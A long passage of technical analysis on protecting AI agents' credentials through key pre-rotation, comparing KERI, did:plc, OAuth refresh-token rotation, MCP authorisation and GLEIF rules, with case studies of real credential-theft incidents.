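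A company can also detect an intrusion without noticing that a credential was stolen. Securonix (2026) describes how Context.ai, an AI company, blocked an intruder from its cloud systems in March 2026 without realising that the intruder had taken OAuth tokens. According to TrendAI, a security firm, one of the tokens gave access to the Google Workspace account of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel disclosed a breach of its internal systems on 19 April, about two months after malware first infected a Context.ai employee's computer. The attacker used a copied token, and neither Securonix nor TrendAI describes a takeover of the key behind it.

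In another incident, the thief may have copied the replacement credentials. In late February 2026, attackers stole a privileged access token from the developers of Trivy, a widely used security scanner. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, says the team rotated its credentials on 1 March but left some old ones valid. On 19 March the attacker used this remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of a Trivy component to malicious code.

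Mondoo, another security company, points out that the team did not revoke all the credentials at once. The rotation took several days, and an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to read the new secrets. Mondoo presents this only as a possibility, and the credentials the team missed could explain the attack on their own.

Of these incidents, Trivy comes closest to an attack on rotation itself, but it would not have been a takeover, because the developers would have kept their access while the thief held a copy of their new secrets. Pre-rotation does not prevent such copying. The commitment fixes which key comes next, but anyone who can read the machine where the operator installs that key can copy it. If the purchasing company rotated to key 1 and installed it on a host still running the malicious code, the thief would have the current key again and a new exposure window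 would begin. The company would have to clean the host or move the agent before rotating.

### How quickly thieves use a key

The delay between theft and first use varies widely. The attacker at Grafana Labs waited two and a half days. At Trigger.dev, a software company, an engineer installed an infected package in November 2025. The company puts the compromise at about 20:27 UTC and the first sign of the attacker at 22:36, just over two hours later. It describes stolen credentials and unauthorised access to its code, but no takeover of a key.

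Misuse can also start before an operator can realistically respond. Northflank, another cloud hosting company, received its first alert about a breach at 11:43 UTC on 30 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that customers noticed unauthorised use of their AI providers' keys the same day. Northflank's engineers reviewed the alert within a minute and made a first network fix by 12:02. But the fix could not cancel keys that the thieves already had, and the thieves could use those keys without replacing them. Northflank had to ask its customers to revoke the keys with each provider, so the exposure window depended on how fast each customer acted.

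Even a short delay before revocation can have lasting effects. Someone used a stolen token to publish an altered version of Cline, an AI coding agent, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, according to OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities. A corrected version appeared at 11:23, and the developers marked the altered one as unsafe at 11:30. They also revoked the token, which the thief had used to publish software, not to change who controlled the account. Revocation did not remove the altered version from computers that had installed it during those eight hours. The altered version did little harm only because the thief's only addition was a command to install another program, and that program was not malicious.

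Attackers now use AI agents to find credentials faster. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications using ARTEX, a framework for running AI agents that test or attack computer systems. Their agents then used those applications to act inside the victims' organisations. Railway's attacker appears to have used a similar tool. When software can find and exploit secrets, an operator can't count on having days between a secret leaking and an attacker using it.

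The secrets that such agents find may be years old, like the ones that still worked when GitGuardian retested them. The incidents with published timelines have much shorter exposure windows, but they are a biased sample. A company can publish a timeline only after it discovers the theft, so the thefts with the longest exposure windows are the least likely to be included.

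## Who should hold the next key

Pre-rotation prevents a takeover only while the next key is out of the thief's reach. The malicious code in the example can read anything on the agent's host, so the company needs to keep the next key where that code can neither copy nor use it. Trust over IP points out that operators can make the next key's storage as secure as they want, because the key signs nothing before the rotation.

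### Four places for the next key

The next key is easiest to keep on the agent's own host, where the agent can rotate keys at any time without involving another machine or a person. But an attacker who breaks into that host gets both keys, so the commitment gives no protection.

A separate signing service keeps the next key on another machine and signs rotations. The malicious code can't read the key there, but if the service signs any event the agent sends, the thief can send one containing the thief's own key X and take over the identity without the next key ever leaving the server. The service should therefore accept rotation requests from the company's staff, not from the agent. If the service holds the next keys for 200 agents, a thief who breaks into it can take over all 200 identities without any of the current keys.

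Some hardware, such as an enclave (a sealed-off area of a processor), can sign with a key without ever releasing it. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) mentions an agent called tee_hee_he, whose enclave had sole custody of its account and wallet keys, so even the developers could not get at them while it ran. Such hardware is less useful for a next key than for a current key. A thief who can use the current key but not copy it has to stay on the machine to keep using it. A takeover needs only one signature from the next key, so if software on the host can ask the device to sign a rotation, the thief has to ask only once. A device that waits for someone to press a button prevents this, but then somebody has to be there for every rotation.

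Finally, the company can keep the next key offline, on paper in a safe or on a laptop that never joins a network. Malicious code on the agent's host can then steal only the current key.

| Place for the next key | What a break-in at the agent's host allows | What a break-in at the store allows | Time to rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's host | Misuse and takeover | The same | Seconds |
| Signing service | Misuse, and takeover if the service signs whatever the agent sends | Takeover of every agent it serves | Seconds |
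| Hardware | Misuse, and takeover if software on the host can request a signature | Takeover, if the thief can make the device sign | Seconds, or longer if someone must press a button |
| Offline storage | Misuse | Takeover, but the thief usually has to be there in person | Minutes to days |

The company can also store several next keys in different places and require two of them for a rotation, so that a single break-in is not enough to rotate the keys.

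### A next key computed from the current one

An operator could avoid storing the next key by computing it from the current one, but this removes the protection completely.

Suzuki built an agent that runs on a test network of the Solana blockchain. A one-way function computes the weights of the agent's small neural network from the agent's private key, and the blockchain rejects any step the agent takes with different weights. The private key is stored unencrypted on one host, and Suzuki accepts that anyone who breaks into the host controls the agent.

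A planned extension would use the same kind of function to compute a child key from the agent's key. Suzuki says this could record a line of descent or a voluntary change of key before any theft, but it couldn't be used for recovery, because anyone who steals the parent key can compute the child key and sign the parent's approval of it. For now, the only remedy after a theft is to start again under an unrelated key, with nothing on the blockchain to link the new identity to the old one. Suzuki says recovery would need fresh randomness and a way to authorise the change that a thief with the leaked key couldn't use. One suggestion is to commit to a recovery key when the agent is created, which is close to what event 0 does in KERI.

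The purchasing company could make the same mistake under KERI. Suppose it computes private key 1 from private key 0 and publishes H(public key 1) as usual. The thief who copies private key 0 at 09:00 computes private key 1 the same way, and at 09:05 writes an event 1 that passes all five of the supplier's checks. Nobody reading the log could have warned the company, because a hash doesn't show how the company made the key.

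A safer method is to compute all the keys from a separate master secret that is never on the agent's host. With a suitable one-way function, a thief can't use key 0 to compute the master secret or key 1. But anyone with the master secret could compute every future key, so the company has to guard it at least as carefully as any one of those keys.

### Custodial rotation

The plain scheme, in which the next key goes on to sign orders, suits a person who manages their own keys, because the same person signs and rotates. It suits an agent less well, because the company would have to take private key 1 out of the safe and copy it to the agent's host, the machine most likely to have malicious code on it. The company couldn't store key 1 in a hardware device that never releases its keys. If the company kept a backup of key 1, both it and the agent could sign orders, and a disputed order could have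 come from either.

The single-use rotation keys described earlier avoid these problems. Trust over IP uses the term *custodial rotation* for an arrangement in which the owner keeps these keys and lets a custodian sign. Here the agent is the custodian and the company is the owner. A0, A1 and so on denote the agent's signing keys, and R1, R2 and so on denote the company's rotation keys.

1. The agent's host creates A0. The company creates R1 offline and sends the host only the hash of public key R1.
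2. The host writes event 0 with A0 as the current key and H(R1) as the commitment, and signs it with A0. The company should check that the published event contains the right hash before it gives the identifier to any supplier, because malicious code already on the host could have inserted a different one.
3. When the company wants to rotate, the agent's host creates A1 and sends the company the public key.
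4. The company creates R2 and writes event 1. The event lists R1 with a signing weight of zero and A1 with a weight of one, and it commits to H(R2). The company signs it with R1, and the agent signs it with A1.
5. The supplier checks that R1 matches the earlier commitment and that A1's signature meets the new signing threshold. From then on it accepts only orders signed with A1.

```
event 0 = (0, identifier, current: A0 with weight 1,
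           next: H(R1))
          signed with A0

event 1 = (1, identifier, H(event 0), current: R1 with weight 0, A1 with weight 1,
           next: H(R2))
          signed with R1 and A1
```

After the theft at 09:00, the company can rotate without the infected host. It can start the agent on a clean machine, create A1 there, and sign the rotation with R1. No private key moves between machines.

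The zero weight prevents anyone who later steals private key R1 from using it to place orders. A thief could still use the key to forge a rotation, so the company should destroy it once its suppliers have the genuine event.

### Frequency against isolation

Custodial rotation requires the company to use a rotation key every time the agent's key changes. If the company rotates every hour to limit undetected misuse, and someone needs 15 minutes to open the safe, sign the event and lock up again, the 24 daily rotations take six hours of work per agent. That is too much work to sustain, so a next key needed every hour has to be online, in a service or device that signs automatically, where a thief can attack it.

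Offline storage works for a few rotations a year, but it also delays emergency rotations. In the earlier comparison, the company rotated instantly. If fetching the key takes two hours, the thief gets eight hours instead of six, and 4,800 calls instead of 3,600. If the company discovers the theft at 18:00 on a Friday and nobody can open the safe until 09:00 on Monday, the thief gets another 63 hours, or 37,800 calls, unless the company persuades its suppliers to suspend the account in the meantime.

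The more the company isolates the next key to prevent takeover, the longer misuse may continue, so no single place for the key is best for both preventing takeover and limiting misuse. The company can use two levels of keys, one that changes often and one that rarely leaves the safe.

### Cooperative delegation

KERI supports two levels through *cooperative delegation*. The company has its own identifier and key event log, and the agent's first event names the company's identifier as its parent. After that, a change to the agent's key is valid only if the company approves it by including a hash of the agent's event in the company's log. The supplier has to check both logs.

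Suppose the agent keeps its next key on its own host so that it can rotate every hour. The malicious code copies both its current and next keys, and the thief signs a valid rotation to key X. The supplier finds no approval in the company's log and rejects the rotation. The company can then clean the host, use the same next key to sign a rotation to keys the thief has never seen, and approve it. Someone who steals only the company's signing key can't rotate the agent's key, because rotation also requires the agent's next key.

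The company might approve the thief's rotation by mistake. This would be final in an ordinary KERI log, but in a delegated log the company can replace the rotation. It signs a different version with the agent's genuine next key and approves that version in a later entry of its own log. Verifiers then switch to the version with the later approval. To do this, the company needs a copy of the agent's next key that the thief can't delete, and it has to act before it approves a second rotation from the thief. Trust over IP warns that recovery is impossible after that, because the next valid signature has to come from a key that only the thief has.

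The protection therefore depends on how carefully the company approves rotations. If rotations are hourly, a program would have to approve them, and a program that approves every correctly signed request adds no protection against a thief who has the agent's next key. Trust over IP recommends that the parent accept only requests with a separate proof of identity, and that it not automatically approve a rotation that replaces too many of the agent's witnesses. The first measure is weak if the proof is on the same host as the keys. Limiting the agent to one approved rotation an hour would probably help more. If the thief's request arrived first, the agent's own request would conflict with it, and the company would learn of the theft within the hour, while it could still reverse the change.

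Delegation suits a company with many agents, since one entry in its log can approve any number of rotations. The company signs these approvals with its own current key, which has to be online. If a thief steals that key as well as an agent's next key, the company can still recover by rotating its own key, because its rotation can supersede the entry containing the false approval. The company needs its own next key only for emergencies and occasional routine changes, so that key can stay in the safe. If a thief gets that key too, the company has no higher-level key to recover with.

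### Losing the next key

A key in a safe can also burn, fade or go missing when an employee leaves. If the company loses its only next key, the agent still has its current key and suppliers still accept its orders. But the company can never rotate again, because only the next key can change the commitment. If someone later steals the current key, the company can shut the thief out only by asking every supplier to stop trusting the identifier.

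The company should therefore move to a new identifier as soon as it notices the loss, while a message signed with the current key is still good evidence that the move is genuine. Delegation doesn't remove the problem, since a delegated rotation still needs the agent's own next key. But it makes the move easier, because the company can approve a replacement identifier in its own log, where suppliers that know the company can find it.

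Web browsers once supported a scheme with a similar commitment, called HTTP public key pinning. A website sent browsers the hashes of certain public keys, known as pins. For a period the site specified, browsers refused to connect unless the site's certificate chain contained one of those keys. *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP* (Evans, 2015) required browsers to ignore the pins unless at least one belonged to a backup key that the site was not yet using. The operator was supposed to keep that key offline and deploy it after losing control of the main one.

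The backup pin did not prevent accidents. In October 2016, most returning visitors to Smashing Magazine, a site for web designers, could not open it for several days. Biilmann explains in *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* that the magazine's certificate was about to expire, so the staff made a new one with a new key and added that key's pin to the site on the same day they started using it. Browsers that had visited earlier still held the old list of three pins, which was valid for a year and did not include the new key. The staff couldn't go back to the old certificate because it had expired.

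Helme's *I'm giving up on HPKP* cites this as the best-known case of a site that lost its pinned keys, but Biilmann describes a different mistake. By his account, the magazine switched to a key it had never announced, although its list had two other pins, both unchanged. A mandatory backup is of little use if staff don't realise they have to switch to it.

Qualys' *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning Dead?* (2016) points out that rotating keys too fast could also lock out visitors who stayed away through several changes, because a site always had to offer a key that matched the pins it had sent to all its earlier visitors. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could also send visitors pins for the attacker's own keys, then demand a ransom for those keys.

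Few sites took the risk of using pinning. *Intent To Deprecate And Remove* (Palmer, 2017) proposed dropping it from Google's Chrome browser and cited Helme's count, which found only 375 of the million most popular sites using it. Palmer knew of no case of hostile pinning, but thought the danger of making a site unusable was real. Chrome removed the feature in January 2019. That November, *intent to unship* (Keeler, 2019) announced that Mozilla was disabling it in Firefox because it had proved "too dangerous to use".

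Pre-rotation avoids some of these problems. If the purchasing company tried to rotate to a key it had not committed to, the supplier would reject the event and keep accepting the old key, and the company could try again with the right one. A supplier that missed several rotations could catch up by reading the log, whereas a browser had only the last set of pins it had received. Pre-rotation also protects the commitment better. A browser replaced its saved pins whenever the site sent new ones over a valid connection, so a thief who had the site's current key and could intercept a visitor's connection could also replace the backup pin.

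Pre-rotation is harsher than pinning in one respect, because a KERI commitment never expires. Pins did expire, and Evans suggested that browsers cap them at about 60 days, so a site that had lost all its keys would eventually become reachable again. The company can reduce the risk of permanent lockout by keeping spare next keys in different places, as long as the rotation threshold still requires more keys than a thief is likely to find.

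### Reversing a takeover within 72 hours

The AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, handles both theft and loss differently. Its accounts mostly use did:plc identifiers. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) lets each identifier have up to five rotation keys, ranked by authority. Any one of them can change the identity's keys on its own, but a higher-ranked key can undo that change, and any later changes that depend on it, within 72 hours. The everyday signing key is separate and can't change the identity unless the owner also lists it as a rotation key.

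The rotation keys are all in a public log, with no commitment to a hidden key, and they remain valid until someone removes them.

The purchasing company could put a low-ranked rotation key in an online service for routine changes and keep the top-ranked key in the safe. If a thief broke into the service at 09:00 on Monday and installed key X, the company would have until 09:00 on Thursday to reverse the change with the top-ranked key. The thief couldn't prevent this by deleting that key from the list, because the reversal starts from the last valid entry, which still includes it. This arrangement gives the company frequent rotation and an offline safeguard without a second identifier.

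A takeover is easier to notice than misuse, because the change appears in a public log and the agent's next order fails. Three days may therefore be enough, even though Salesloft took at least twelve to detect the misuse of its Drift tokens. A company that watches the log could respond within minutes, but one that rarely uses its agent might miss the deadline.

Losing the top key is also less serious than losing a KERI next key. AT Protocol's *Account Recovery* says that an owner who loses it loses only that way of recovering the account, since the other rotation keys still work. By default, the server that hosts an account holds its only rotation key, and the guide says most users don't need their own. It suggests that users who want one can register several and store them in different places.

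Theft of the top key, however, is at least as bad as theft of a KERI next key. Nobody can undo the thief's changes, because no key ranks higher. If the company uses a lower-ranked key to remove the stolen one from the list, the thief has 72 hours to reverse the removal.

The time limit also requires a central directory server, which receives every change, records when it arrived and applies the 72-hour rule. The server can't forge a change, because it has none of the rotation keys, but it can refuse a valid one or present the wrong version of a disputed history. KERI has no such server, and a supplier can rely on a rotation without a parent identity as soon as it accepts it. Under did:plc, the supplier must wait three days to be certain that a new key will remain valid, unless the top-ranked key signed the change.

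## Adding a committed next key to API keys, OAuth tokens and workload certificates

KERI and did:plc serve identities whose owners manage their own keys. Most agents use credentials issued by someone else, and the issuer can usually cancel a stolen credential and issue another. Whether a committed next key would improve on this depends on what the issuer requires before replacing a credential. If a copy of the current credential is enough, the operator can lose the account, as the purchasing company did at 09:05. If the issuer requires something the thief doesn't have, the takeover fails even without a commitment.

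### Who authorises the replacement

Replacing a static API key usually requires a separate login, but some services let an API key create further keys. On those services, a thief can use a stolen key to create a second one, which the operator may not notice when deleting the first.

An OAuth access token can't renew itself either. When it expires, the agent has to return to the authorisation server, often with a refresh token so that the user doesn't have to log in again. OAuth calls the program that asks for tokens a client. A confidential client, which can keep a secret of its own, must also identify itself whenever it refreshes. A public client can't keep such a secret, so a thief may need only a copy of its refresh token to get new access tokens. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, classes a desktop assistant acting for a user as a public client.

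A confidential client may identify itself with a registered key pair. The server stores the public key and sets its own rule for changing it. One server may require an administrator to log in, while another may accept a change signed with the current key, which would repeat the supplier's mistake. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends a newer arrangement in which the client's identifier is a web address and the server fetches the client's details from a file there. If that file lists the client's public key, anyone who can edit the website can replace the key without the old one.

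Workload certificates identify running programs, called workloads, and Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as one more workload. They recommend systems such as SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely deployed standard for identifying workloads. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer gathers evidence about the program and its surroundings, such as the software it contains and the platform it runs on, and checks it against the operator's policy. This is a form of attestation. The issuer then provides a short-lived certificate with a new key pair, and it can repeat the checks at each renewal.

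The old key doesn't authorise the new one, so a thief who takes a certificate to another machine can't renew it without faking the evidence. Malicious code that stays on the right machine may still pass, because the platform and the approved software are as expected.

Kasselman and colleagues want agents to use these credentials instead of long-lived client secrets whenever they authenticate as clients to an OAuth server. If an older system accepts neither certificates nor the related tokens, the agent can exchange its main credential for one the system accepts. The workload identity group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has adopted the Kasselman draft and replaced it with a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims.

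A self-managed identifier, such as a KERI identifier, has no issuer. Its own keys have to authorise every change.

| Credential | What authorises the replacement | Is a copy of the current credential enough? | What a committed next key would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | A login to the service's account page | No, unless the key can create other keys | Little |
| OAuth access token | A refresh token, the client's own credential or a new login | No | Nothing |
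| Refresh token of a public client | The current refresh token | Yes, unless the server ties it to a key | A way to tell the operator from the thief |
| Refresh token of a confidential client | The current refresh token and the client's own credential | No, but a thief may copy both | The same, if the thief has both |
| Registered client key | An administrator, the current key or control of a website | Sometimes | Most where the current key or the website is enough |
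| Workload certificate | The issuer's checks on the program and its surroundings | No | Little, and it would complicate restarts |
| Self-managed identifier | The next key, or the current key if there is no commitment | Only if there is no commitment | Protection that no issuer can provide |

Committing to a next key could make workload certificates harder to use. Because SPIFFE supplies a new key pair with each certificate, the company can move its agent to a new machine without transferring a key. With a commitment, someone would have to get the committed key to that machine or sign on the machine's behalf from elsewhere. If the key were lost, a routine restart could leave the agent without an identity.

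### Where an issuer can undo a theft

Trust over IP explains KERI's strict rules for rotation keys by arguing that the keys controlling an identity need more protection in KERI than in systems with an administrator. An administrator decides which key belongs to which identity and can use the same "administrative fiat" to restore an identity after a theft. In KERI, the link between key and identity is purely cryptographic, so nobody can restore an identity once a thief has fully captured the keys that control it.

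The same reasoning suggests that a committed next key matters less for credentials that have an issuer. If the supplier can cancel the thief's key and reinstate the company, the takeover at 09:05 lasts only until it does so. Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the stolen Drift tokens without a committed key. A commitment would save the purchasing company a phone call and some hours of disruption, but the company could recover its account without one.

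KERI's designers see this power as a weakness too. Trust over IP's *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI)*, version 1.0 of the specification, points out that a certificate authority only asserts that a key belongs to a name, so an attacker who deceives the authority can get a valid certificate for the wrong key. When the authority replaces a certificate, nothing cryptographic connects the new key to the old one, and the verifier has to take the change on trust. The objection is fair, because staff who can return an account to its owner can also be tricked into giving it to a thief.

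How far the company can rely on an issuer depends on how the issuer might fail.

Suppose a thief has already replaced the company's key, and the supplier's support desk takes two days to confirm who the company is. At ten calls a minute, the thief can make 28,800 calls in that time. If the supplier had held a commitment to the company's next key, the thief could not have replaced the key, and the company could have rotated it as soon as it noticed the theft. An account page behind a separate login would have given nearly the same protection.

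If the authorisation server is unreachable, so is any commitment stored on it. Short-lived access tokens soon expire, and neither the agent nor the thief can get new ones, so the outage limits misuse but also stops the agent. To rotate keys during an outage, the company needs tool services that keep their own copies of the commitment, as the supplier does under KERI.

A self-managed identifier has a bigger advantage if the issuer shuts down for good or closes the company's account. The Model Context Protocol forbids a client from reusing one authorisation server's client credentials with another, and requires it to register again when the server changes. The company would have to set up its agent again with the new issuer, but it could keep a KERI identifier.

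A compromised issuer is the hardest case. An attacker who controls the authorisation server can issue tokens in the agent's name without any of the agent's keys, and can overwrite a commitment stored in the server's database. The commitment prevents this only if tool services check it themselves and reject anything from the issuer that conflicts with it. But then the issuer can no longer help a company recover from losing its next key.

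As a compromise, the issuer could request an override of the commitment that takes effect only after several days, during which the operator could cancel it with the committed key. As with the 72-hour rule in did:plc, the operator would have to notice the request in time.

### What happens when the thief refreshes first

Refresh tokens of public clients are a common case in which the current credential can be enough to obtain the next. RFC 9700, the IETF's current advice on OAuth security (January 2025), requires servers either to tie these tokens to a key or to use *refresh-token rotation*, in which every refresh cancels the old token and returns a new one.

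Under refresh-token rotation, the server records which tokens belong to the same *grant*, the permission the user originally gave. With *reuse detection*, if someone presents a cancelled token, the server revokes the active token too, because two parties may have copies of the cancelled one.

Suppose the purchasing agent is a public client with access tokens that last 15 minutes. Arcade.dev, a company that connects agents to tools, gives 15 minutes to an hour as a typical range. At 09:00 the agent receives a new access token and a refresh token, T1, and the malicious code copies T1.

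1. At 09:05 the thief presents T1. The server cancels it and returns an access token valid until 09:20 and a new refresh token, T2.
2. At 09:15 the agent's access token expires, and the agent presents T1. The server recognises a cancelled token and revokes T2. It can't tell which of the two parties is the thief.
3. At 09:20 the thief's access token expires. Neither party can refresh, so someone at the company has to authorise the agent again.

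The thief has had 15 minutes, or 150 calls. A thief who refreshed again just before 09:15 would have an access token until almost 09:30 and could make 250 calls in all. The stolen keys in the earlier comparison allowed 3,600. The total is lower here because the server detects the theft at the agent's next refresh, without help from the company.

If the agent refreshes first, the thief's copy of T1 is already invalid, and presenting it triggers the same revocation. This protects the supplier, but anyone who finds an old refresh token in a log file may also be able to stop the agent. A network fault can stop it too, because if the server's reply to a refresh is lost, the agent will try the old token again, and the server can't distinguish this from a theft.

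Malicious code that stays on the host can avoid detection by copying each new access token and never using the refresh token. Reuse detection also fails if the agent doesn't refresh again, for example because it has finished its work. The thief then has the only active refresh token, and nobody will present the old one.

The IETF says refresh tokens should expire when a client has been inactive for some time, but this doesn't stop a thief who keeps refreshing. Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, notes that OAuth 2.0 itself sets no rule for when refresh tokens expire. Watson's draft would have servers tell clients how long they may hold a refresh token without using it and when the user's authorisation ends. In one example, these limits are seven days and ten days. A thief who refreshes daily never reaches the seven-day limit but loses access after ten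 days, because refreshing doesn't extend the authorisation. The draft doesn't require servers to set such limits.

### The Model Context Protocol's rules

Many agents encounter these rules through MCP. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) says that an agent reaching an MCP server over the web should use the protocol's OAuth rules. Programs that exchange data through standard input and output on the same machine should instead take their credentials from the environment, usually from settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts.

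For a local server, MCP leaves the choice of credential to the operator, and the credential is often a static API key. The key's issuer sets the rules for how the company can replace it. Malicious code on the host can often read the settings that hold the key, and moving to the new version of MCP will not by itself change that.

For remote connections, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says authorisation servers should issue short-lived access tokens and must rotate refresh tokens for public clients. Clients must keep refresh tokens confidential in storage and must not assume a server will issue one. The agent sends its access token as a bearer token in every request.

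The Arcade.dev engineer who contributed the new guidance says that before this release, clients handled refresh tokens inconsistently and some never requested one. More clients will probably request them now. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, says refresh tokens matter more for agents because an agent may keep working long after the user has left. They are also more valuable to steal, because a thief can renew access overnight when nobody is present.

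### A committed key for an OAuth grant

Reuse detection can show that something is wrong but not which client is the rightful one, so the server locks out both the rightful client and the thief. A committed next key could allow the server to tell them apart.

The following is a proposed design for the purchasing agent, not a deployed standard. It borrows custodial rotation from KERI. A0 is the agent's signing key, and R1 is the company's rotation key, which is never on the agent's host. When the company authorises the agent, the authorisation server saves public key A0 and the hash of public key R1 with the grant.

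```
grant = (identifier, number 0, public key A0, H(public key R1))

refresh(request):
    1. the refresh token is the active one for this grant
    2. the grant's current key signed the request
    if both hold: return a new access token and refresh token

change_key(request):
    1. request.server          == this server
    2. request.grant           == grant.identifier
    3. request.number          == grant.number + 1
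    4. H(request.rotation_key) == grant.commitment
    5. the rotation key and the new agent key both signed the request
    if all hold: save the new agent key, commitment and number
                 revoke all tokens issued under the old key
```

The agent can refresh by itself with A0, but only R1 can authorise a change from A0 to A1. A key change doesn't require the refresh token, because the company may be starting again on a clean machine after the thief has taken everything on the old one. The server's name and the number in the request prevent anyone from replaying it at another server or using it twice. The agent signs with A1 to show that it has the new key.

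A thief who copies only the access token can use it for at most 15 minutes if it is a bearer token, and not at all if it is tied to A0.

A thief who copies only the refresh token can't refresh without a signature by A0. The commitment makes no difference to either theft.

The commitment matters when malicious code copies everything on the host, including A0 and both tokens. The thief refreshes at 09:05, and the server detects the conflict when the agent refreshes at 09:15. Under RFC 9700, someone would have to authorise the agent again. In this design, the server suspends the grant and waits for a request signed with R1. The company starts the agent on a clean host, creates A1 there and sends the key change. The server then lifts the suspension, and the agent resumes under the same grant. A request from the thief would fail check 4.

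Reuse detection also limits what the thief can do while the company fetches the rotation key from a safe. If fetching R1 takes two hours, the agent is idle for that long, but the thief's last access token expires by 09:30. In the KERI example, the thief could keep ordering during those two hours. Reuse detection doesn't help if the thief avoids refreshing, because then the company has to detect the theft some other way.

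Requiring a login offers much of the same protection. If the server refuses to change A0 until the account's owner logs in again, the thief can't install a new key, and nobody has to store R1. The committed key is more useful for an agent that acts on its own behalf, with no user to log in. It also helps if the thief has stolen the login, which is plausible because many people give agents their personal credentials.

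But the server then has to refuse a key change from someone who has only the login. If a password reset or a call to the support desk can replace the key, a thief will use that route and ignore the commitment. Closing these routes makes losing R1 more serious, as in KERI.

Services with plain API keys could use a simpler version, also a construction, that needs no signatures. The service stores the hash of the next API key, a random string that only the operator has. To rotate, the operator sends this string and the hash of the key that will follow it. A thief with only the current key can't supply the string. However, anyone who intercepts the request learns the new API key, whereas a signed request never contains a private key.

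### Letting a gateway check the log

The OAuth design mainly requires changes to the authorisation server. Tool services that already check tokens tied to a key can keep working unchanged, but those that accept only bearer tokens would have to start checking signatures to get the full protection.

Supporting KERI directly demands more of each tool service, which would have to do all the work of a KERI verifier, including deciding how to handle conflicting histories. Four services might agree to this for a good customer, but hundreds of unrelated ones probably would not.

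A gateway could do the checking for them and issue tokens that they already accept:

1. The agent sends the gateway a fresh request that names the supplier, signed with its current key.
2. The gateway fetches any new events from the agent's log, applies the five checks and confirms that enough witnesses have signed receipts. It may also ask watchers for conflicting versions.
3. If the signature matches the current key, the gateway issues an access token that is valid for 15 minutes and only at that supplier.
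4. The supplier checks the token as it would check one from any other authorisation server it trusts.

This resembles the credential exchange that Kasselman and colleagues describe for older systems, with a key event log as the starting point. It also suits MCP, whose servers must reject tokens issued for a different server. A thief who copies the token for one supplier can't use it at the other three.

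However, the gateway is also an issuer, so an attacker who controls it can create tokens for every agent it serves, whatever the agents' logs contain. If the company runs the gateway, the log adds little, because the company could replace A0 in its own database after a theft. The log is more useful when each supplier runs its own gateway, or when outside firms run gateways for many operators. The company could then publish one rotation for all the gateways, and no gateway's staff would have to judge who owns the agent.

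A rotation doesn't revoke tokens that the gateway has already issued. Suppose the company rotates at 11:00 and the gateway reads the log every five minutes. In the worst case, the thief gets one last token just before 11:05 and can use it until almost 11:20. At ten calls a minute, this allows up to 200 calls after the rotation.

The supplier could shorten this time by checking each token with the gateway before accepting an order. The gateway would reject the thief's token once it had a record of the rotation, but every order would need an extra query, and a gateway outage would stop all orders. Kasselman and colleagues also describe the OpenID Shared Signals Framework, in which services subscribe to notices of security events such as revocations. When a notice arrives, the services must stop accepting the affected tokens without undue delay. The remaining exposure depends on how quickly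 the notices travel and how many suppliers subscribe.

Tokens further down the chain can last longer. Kasselman and colleagues allow a tool to exchange the agent's access token for a new one to call another service. If the thief's order led the supplier to obtain a token for a courier's booking system, that token has its own expiry time, and the courier may never learn of the company's rotation.

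Refresh tokens would be the most dangerous credentials to leave active after a rotation, because a thief could keep renewing access under a key that the company had already replaced. The gateway should either issue none, so that the agent has to sign with its current key each time it needs an access token, or revoke them all when it detects a rotation.

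## How agent sessions differ from long-lived human keys

One documented use of pre-rotation is among people who sign on behalf of organisations. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of identification codes for companies. It also runs a system of digital credentials, called vLEIs, that company officers use to prove whom they sign for. GLEIF authorises other firms to issue these credentials, and the issuers' identities run on KERI. The rules for the issuers' keys are designed for a few careful people working on a slow schedule, conditions that don't apply to an agent.

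### Rules for keys that people hold

GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework v4.0 Technical Requirements Part 1* (2026) requires the highest level of protection for next keys. GLEIF's own root identity has no parent, so nobody could restore it if a thief captured its next keys. GLEIF therefore creates and stores the root keys in enclaves, each in a different place. GLEIF delegates each issuer's identity and can help recover it, so the framework only recommends enclaves for issuers. But each issuer must have at least three signers who keep their keys in separate places, and any two of them can act.

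Routine rotations should be six months to two years apart, on an unpredictable schedule. An issuer must ask GLEIF for approval to rotate sooner. The key holders' names are confidential, and so are the time and place of a rotation until it is over. The secrecy makes sense because the next keys leave storage only during a rotation.

If a key has probably been stolen, the issuer must rotate it, report the recovery to GLEIF within 24 hours of learning of the theft, investigate the cause at its own expense, and supply an explanation for a public registry. GLEIF confirms the recovery rotation in its own log and can make the issuer replace every affected credential.

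These rules suit a key whose misuse is visible and largely reversible. A thief who issues a false credential leaves a trace in a registry that the issuer has to monitor, and the issuer can revoke the credential. The purchasing company has no similar way to undo the purchase of forty pumps.

### What changes when the signer is an agent

Agents' working lives vary more than people's. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, describes some agents that exist for only a single call and others that work for hours or days across several services without logging in again. GLEIF's shortest routine key-rotation interval, six months, is long enough for about 17,500 consecutive 15-minute sessions.

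An agent making ten calls a minute signs 14,400 times a day. Two officers couldn't approve each signature, so the key has to be kept where the program can use it unattended. The company could still require two people for a rotation, which is rare, but this wouldn't protect the key the agent signs with every day. GLEIF's 24-hour reporting deadline is reasonable for an issuer, but it would give a thief with the agent's key enough time to make 14,400 calls at the same rate.

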